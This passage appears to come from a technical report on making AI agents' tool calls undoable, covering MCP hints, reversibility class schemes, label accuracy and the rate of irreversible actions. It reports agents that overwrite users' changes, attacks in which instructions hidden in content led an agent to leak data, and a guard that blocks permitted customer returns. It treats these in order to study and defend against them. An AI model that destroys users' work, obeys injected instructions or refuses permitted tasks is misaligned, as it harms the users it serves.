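`UPDATE products SET price = 8 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 10`

If somebody has since changed the price to 12, this command changes no rows. A later edit to a different product doesn't block it, and in the experiment a reverse update of this kind restored the target row and kept the other edit. The "file unchanged" condition is much stricter, because any edit to the file blocks the inverse. It is safest to start with a condition that covers everything the inverse would overwrite, and then to make the inverse overwrite less where possible.

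Comparing values can miss later changes. Suppose an agent closes a ticket by mistake, Ana reopens it, and a week later Ben solves the problem and closes it properly. The ticket's status is "closed", just as the agent left it, so an undo that checks only the status would reopen Ben's ticket. Checking a version number that goes up with every change would prevent this.

#### Checking and undoing in one step

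Someone could add a row after the undo program finds the table empty but before it drops the table. In SQLite, the program can prevent this by counting the rows and dropping the table in one transaction started with `BEGIN IMMEDIATE`, which keeps other connections from writing until the transaction ends. For a Git branch, `git update-ref` can check that the branch still points to the expected commit before moving it, much as `--force-with-lease` does for a push.

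Waghmare and Sufi always let the later write finish before starting the undo, so they didn't test whether any of these safeguards work when two programs write at the same time.

#### After the undo stops

When the condition fails, the agent's mistake remains and somebody has to decide what to do about it. A condition that always failed would protect all later work but never undo anything, so tests should measure both how often later work is preserved and how often the mistake is undone. OpenAI ran a similar test on ordinary tasks in July 2026, inserting user changes into an agent's workspace. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for not overwriting the changes, but only 0.44 for also completing the task correctly.

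Published results give reason for caution about letting an agent decide for itself what to revert. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test that required agents to revert their own changes after long stretches of work while leaving simulated user changes alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.57 for preserving the user's work and 0.52 for perfect reversion, up from 0.18 for GPT-5.4. Newer models are probably better at this. In September's workplace tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) found no destructive actions by Astra, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol without a confirmation policy, but those tests didn't measure reversion. A condition in the undo software takes little work to add and doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

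### What a condition can miss

A condition usually covers only the data that the call changed directly. Suppose an agent closes a ticket, and an automatic rule then removes Ana as its assignee. The status is still "closed", so the condition holds, and the undo reopens the ticket but leaves it unassigned. The best way to find such side effects is to run the call and its inverse on a test copy and compare everything within the boundary, which is how the missing merge markers were found.

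Later work can also depend on the mistake without touching the same data. If an agent adds a function to a program and a colleague calls it from another file, removing the function causes no text conflict but breaks the program. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about merging agents' work line by line, which can produce code that doesn't compile.

They also measured a case on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had put the wrong *image*, the packaged program that a service runs, on three services:

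1. Agent A listed the services with the wrong image.
2. Agent B read the image of one of them and created a *canary* with the same image. A canary is a trial copy that later takes a small share of real traffic.
3. Agent A restored the right image on the three services in its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. Restoring the three old values was correct, and a condition on each value would have held. The canary didn't exist when agent A made its list, and no alarm would have fired until the canary began to receive traffic.

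If every later write also has a logged inverse, then instead of stopping, software can undo the writes from the newest back through the mistake and repeat all of them except the mistake. On the counter, it would restore 15 to undo the `set to 0`, subtract 5 to undo the mistake, and set the counter to 0 again, leaving 0 instead of −5. Lyu and colleagues' system uses a similar procedure to put several agents' writes into a fixed order. On ten workloads with conflicting agents, its correctness was within 5% of running the agents one at a time, while agents without coordination passed 13% of trials.

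Repeating agent B's write would recreate the faulty canary, because B chose the image based on what it had read. The system therefore notifies an agent when something it read has changed, and the agent decides which of its own actions to redo. In 5% of trials with DeepSeek v4 flash, a low-cost model, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered.

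## How agent systems label operations, and how accurate the labels are

Before an agent's call runs, the software around the agent has to decide whether to allow it, ask a person, or save a copy of the affected data first. The software has the tool's name, description and the call's arguments, but not its result. Many systems therefore rely on labels that somebody attached to the tool in advance.

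### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. A *server* offers the tools, and a *client*, the program that runs the model, calls them. A server's developer can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool. The schema of the Model Context Protocol defines them as follows:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
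|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The latest revision of the standard is dated July 28, 2026, and its changelog lists no changes to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

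None of the hints names an inverse, and they are a poor guide to whether one exists. An honest developer might label five tools like this:

| Tool | Destructive | Open-world | What an undo needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rename_file`, which rejects names in use | True, because it doesn't only add things | False | The arguments |
| `delete_page`, with soft delete | True | False | The arguments, until the purge |
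| `delete_page`, with hard delete | True | False | A copy saved beforehand |
| `create_issue` | False | False | The number in the reply |
| `send_email` | False | True | No inverse once somebody reads it |

The two versions of `delete_page` have identical hints, although one is easy to undo and the other may be impossible to undo. Sending an email only adds something, so it isn't "destructive" in this sense.

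The idempotent hint is the one most closely related to whether a call can be undone from its arguments alone, but it is evidence that the call can't be. As shown earlier, an idempotent call that can run in any state and changes something has no argument-only inverse. A client can therefore treat the hint as a sign that a call is safe to retry, but not that it can be undone. Some reversible tools may still carry the hint. For example, if `rename_file` fails when repeated, the second call has no additional effect, so a developer could reasonably mark the tool idempotent.

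Hints can be false. A malicious developer can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) adds that many servers provide no hints, and that most clients trust a server once it is installed.

Other parts of a tool's definition can be more useful for undo. A developer can publish an output schema, which describes the fields in the tool's reply. If the schema for `create_issue` includes the new issue's number, the client can check in advance that the reply will contain the number it needs to delete the issue. The definition also has a `_meta` field for custom information. A company that runs both the server and the client could use this field to name each tool's inverse, but other companies' clients would ignore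 the entry.

### Zhai and colleagues' four classes

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies actions so that an agent can adapt when its user changes their mind partway through a task.

| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | An inverse undoes the action exactly | Setting a flag, undone by unsetting it |
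| Compensable | There is no exact inverse, but a later action gives an acceptable result | Sending an email, followed by a correction |
| Irreversible | There is no compensation, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup |

"Idempotent" here means read-only, which is narrower than the usual meaning. `set to 5` is idempotent in the usual sense, but it changes the counter.

The flag example doesn't satisfy the paper's own definition if the flag may already be set:

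| Flag at the start | After "set flag" | After "unset flag" | Restored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Off | Yes |
| On | On | Off | No |

Flagging a message as important has the same problem as the planning action add-f. If Ana had already flagged the message, undoing the agent's call would remove her flag.

The reversible class also doesn't distinguish actions by where the information needed to undo them is found. An action belongs to the class if an inverse exists, whether or not the inverse can be worked out from the log. Creating an issue would presumably count as reversible, although undoing it requires the issue number from the reply. So would an HTTP PUT with an `If-Match` condition, although undoing it requires a copy of the old page. Software therefore can't determine from the label alone whether to keep the arguments, keep the reply or save a copy.

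Zhai and colleagues tested their software in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, on simulated tasks such as planning an event. In each run, the user made a request that conflicted with something the agent had already done. The software goes back to the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse, compensates for it and replans the rest. The results scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for undoing everything and starting over. But the software discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.4.

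Good labels can therefore save a lot of work. The simulated tools came with their labels, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it is to label real tools correctly. The published algorithm undoes actions from the oldest to the newest, which can fail when a later action depends on an earlier one, as in the Rails migration that renamed a table.

### POLAR's search for an inverse

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for an inverse before each call that changes data. A person first records how each tool can be undone, choosing from five relations. Each relation gives a score between 0 and 1, which can depend on that person's confidence in the entry.

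| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the call exactly | *w* |
| The tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the call, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The call uses up something that can't be replaced | 0 |
| The call has an effect outside the system | 0 |

For example, a compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.05 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855. If an undo takes several steps, its score is the lowest of the steps' scores. POLAR blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence of undo steps.

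Taking the lowest score means that one irreversible step is enough to block a sequence, but also that ten cancellations, each with a small fee, score the same as one. POLAR adds up the losses, but it uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

The relations describe some real differences accurately. In the airline tasks, canceling a reservation and booking the same flights again produces a new reservation number, so Kang and colleagues treat the new booking as a compensation. No airline tool is an exact inverse of another.

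POLAR was tested with six mostly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each of the 18 combinations of model and company had 150 attempted runs with POLAR and 150 without it. The reward, which measures whether the agent completed the task correctly, improved with POLAR in eight combinations. Four of these were in the airline tasks, where it rose by 0.11 to 0.18. In the shop tasks, it fell for five of the six models, or for four if only matching pairs of runs are compared.

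The losses in the shop probably came from blocking actions that customers wanted. With gpt-oss-120B, POLAR blocked the tool for returning delivered items 150 times, and the average reward fell from 0.46 to 0.21. A return may be hard to undo, but an agent can't do its job if it refuses every return. A reversibility label can help decide how carefully to check a call, but it doesn't show whether the user asked for the action.

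The gains on the airline tasks may not come from finding inverses either. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses between tools. The airline tools have none, so this blocked nearly every change, but the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Presumably many airline tasks should end in a refusal, so an agent that does very little can score well. None of the 1,745 blocked calls had an independent label for whether it would have caused harm.

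### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme has five levels:

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing changes within the declared boundary |
| R1: restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change |
| R2: compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable result at a limited cost |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
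| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it |

By default, the software requires a person's approval before any call at R2 or above. The client's usual permissions apply to R0 and R1 calls.

Each tool starts with a level based on the worst thing it can do, and rules can lower that level for particular arguments. For example, if a file editing tool has an option to preview a change without making it, a rule can lower calls that use that option to R0. If no rule matches, the call keeps the tool's original level. An unknown tool without trusted hints gets R4.

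Saving a copy can also lower an operation's level, which is a sensible way to handle a blind overwrite. A company can declare that it backs up a private file before each edit, which makes the edit R1. The backup must succeed before the call runs, or the original level applies.

The R1 level still groups together calls whose earlier state may be recorded in the log, in a backup or in the server's history. None of the three schemes has a separate class for calls that can be undone from their arguments alone.

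#### The registry's labels

Waghmare and Sufi applied the levels to the 536 tools in their registry. They labeled 333 tools R0. Of the other 203, which can have some effect, they labeled 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 (57%) R4, or "irreversible".

A tool's label reflects its worst effect, so a tool that can run any database command gets R4 even if most people use it for small corrections. The 57% figure therefore doesn't mean that 57% of changes are impossible to undo. The registry's tool for changing data in SQLite is labeled R4, but in the experiments described earlier, a saved value was enough to undo its updates. The R1 label on Git's commit tool understates how hard its effects are to undo, since the documented undo failed to restore a merge.

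Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with MCP's hints. They had to translate the hints first, using these rules:

| Hints | Level |
|---|---|
| Read-only | R0 |
| Not read-only, open-world | R4 |
| Not read-only, closed, not destructive | R1 |
| Not read-only, closed, destructive | R3 |

Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (25%) had a different label in the registry. The hints gave a higher level than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the software asks a person. Software that followed the hints would not ask for 20 tools where the registry requires it, and would ask for 41 where the registry doesn't.

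These figures measure disagreement, and either side may be wrong. The registry's labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with help from AI. Some of the differences come from translating hints into labels. No combination of hints translates to R2, so all 13 tools with that label and usable hints were bound to differ. A read-only tool that lacks the read-only hint becomes R4 under the default values, and that difference would reflect the missing hint rather than a disagreement about the tool.

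#### The review of 150 tools

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the registry. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The ratings mostly agree on tools that change nothing and tools with permanent effects. They agree on only 17 of the 80 tools in between, where the label depends most on details such as who may have seen a change and who has permission to reverse it. In the review, 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools received a different label.

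The overall match of 51% can understate or overstate how accurate the labels are. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, although these make up only 9% of the registry. Weighting each level by its share of the registry raises the match to about 74%. But Sufi's ratings weren't an independent check, because he is one of the registry's two creators and, for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings proposed by an AI in batches. Some of the matches could therefore be shared mistakes.

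At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. It proposed R0 for `browser_find`, which searches a web page. It overlooked an option, not evident from the tool's name, to save the results to a file under a chosen filename.

Measuring how accurate the labels are requires running each tool from a range of starting states, trying to undo its effects and comparing the results. Waghmare and Sufi did this for only a few tools. They also ran 738 checks of their rules, all of which passed, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules without testing whether the rules are right.

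### Closing a browser tab

Sometimes a tool's name and arguments together aren't enough to choose a label. For example, an agent might close a tab in which somebody has typed a long message but not sent it. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the message comes back after opening the page again or using the browser's command to reopen a closed tab. They ran the tests in Chromium, Firefox and Safari with several kinds of editor.

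| Where the message was | Open the page again | Reopen the tab in Chromium or Firefox | Reopen the tab in Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, not saved | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Plain text box, with every change saved on the computer | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Plain text box, with only the first edit saved | First edit only | Kept | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, not saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

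The log entry, for example `close tab 3`, could be the same in every case, but whether the message survives depends on how the website's developers built the editor, which browser is running and how somebody tries to recover the text. The registry labels closing the browser R3 and the reviewer rated it R4, but if the site saves every change, reopening the page restores the message.

The tests used two short texts, with one repeat of each. They also ran Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that no single label is right for this tool. An agent can avoid the problem by copying the message somewhere first or by leaving the tab open.

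A call's effect can also depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, fetching a web page can disclose a password the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore raises a call to R4 if the call can send data out and the agent has already read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They applied this rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two benchmarks. In some runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. The rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular call, while asking before every write would have stopped 18. The rule would have stopped the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have led to 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 for asking before every write.

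### Shells and SQL

Some tools accept a whole program as an argument. A shell tool can run `ls`, which lists files, or `rm -rf`, which deletes them. In the MCP documentation, an example tool called `execute_sql` takes a region and any SQL query. A hint applies to the whole tool, so `SELECT 1` and `DROP TABLE orders` get the same hint.

A tool that runs shell commands has to be labeled either for the worst case or separately for each command. Reading the command helps in simple cases, but the text of many commands doesn't show what they will do. `python cleanup.py` may delete one temporary file or a whole project, depending on the script, and the same command can do something else after somebody edits the script.

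SQL looks easier because most queries that only read data start with `SELECT`. But in PostgreSQL, a query that starts this way can also change the database:

| Query | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders` | Normally reads the orders |
| `SELECT * INTO old_orders FROM orders` | Creates a new table |
| `SELECT setval('order_numbers', 1)` | Resets a counter |
| `SELECT close_old_tickets()` | Runs a function that somebody wrote, which may change anything |
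| `SELECT 1; DROP TABLE orders` | Deletes a table, if the tool accepts several commands at once |

Searching for dangerous words such as `DROP` would miss the second, third and fourth rows. Waghmare and Sufi recommend instead that a rule lower the level only for a narrow form known to be safe. They tested three simple queries on a real PostgreSQL database, which checks those queries but not every query the rules might accept.

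A read-only database account is more reliable than any label, because the database rejects any change the agent attempts, however the agent phrases it. The exception is changes made through functions that run with their owner's permissions. An agent that needs to make changes can use separate tools for common ones, such as `set_ticket_status`, which takes the old and new status as arguments. These tools are much easier to label and undo than `execute_sql`.

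A client could also query the server about a particular call before running it. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes adding this to MCP. The client would send the intended arguments to a new method, `tools/resolve`, and receive information specific to that call. For example, a wiki's server could check whether a page is in a section with soft delete. A shell's server would still have trouble labeling `python cleanup.py`. The proposal isn't part of MCP's July 2026 revision.

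### Reverse calls written by a model

Writing an inverse for every tool by hand takes time, so several researchers have proposed letting a model do it. In an early example, *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a reverse call alongside the call it proposes. The user looks at the result after the call has run and can then ask the system to undo it. To be safe, the system must also limit the damage from calls that can't be reversed.

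According to Kang and colleagues, *SagaLLM* (2025) has a model write compensating actions while it plans a task, and runs them in reverse order if a step fails, as in a saga. POLAR can also use a model to draft relations for a new tool from its documentation. But it doesn't apply the drafts until a person approves them, and the experiments didn't test how many were correct.

What a model can contribute depends on where the missing information lies:

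| Call | What a model can write before the call | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| `rename_file a b` | `rename_file b a` | Nothing, if `b` was unused |
| `create_issue "Login fails"` | `delete_issue`, with a gap for the number | The number from the reply |
| `write_file notes.txt "Done"` | `write_file notes.txt`, with a gap for the text | The old text |
| `set_flag 7` | `unset_flag 7` | Whether the flag was already set |

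A better model may be more likely to detect the last problem. It can't recover the old contents of `notes.txt` from the call, but it can write code that reads the file first. It is therefore most useful to ask the model for a complete undo procedure, including what to save before the call and what to take from the reply.

It also makes sense to write this procedure once, when a developer adds the tool, instead of before every call. The developer can then test it on a copy of the system from awkward starting states, such as a flag already set or a filename already in use. A model could write those tests too.

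### How often agents take irreversible actions

The registry counts tools, so it reveals little about how agents use them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess tool calls made through the company's public API. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. By comparison, 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are labeled R4.

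The two figures are compatible because agents read far more often than they write. In the ordinary benchmark runs that Waghmare and Sufi analyzed, a rule of asking before every write would have led to a question on only about 22% of the 8,761 calls.

Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools that are read-only or reversible. They conclude that if the ratio is 75%, at least a quarter of the actions in a run should be hard or impossible to undo. They overlook that an agent may use some tools more often than others. An agent with three tools for reading files and one for sending email has a ratio of 75%, but it might read 19 files and send one message, so only 5% of its calls would be impossible to undo.

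Anthropic's figure is an estimate too. Claude judged the calls from their context and didn't try to undo them, so it could have mistaken a hard delete for a soft one or missed an automatic notification. The average also covers very different work, and an agent that answers customers' emails will take irreversible actions far more often than one that edits code. At 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 calls a day would still take about four irreversible actions daily.
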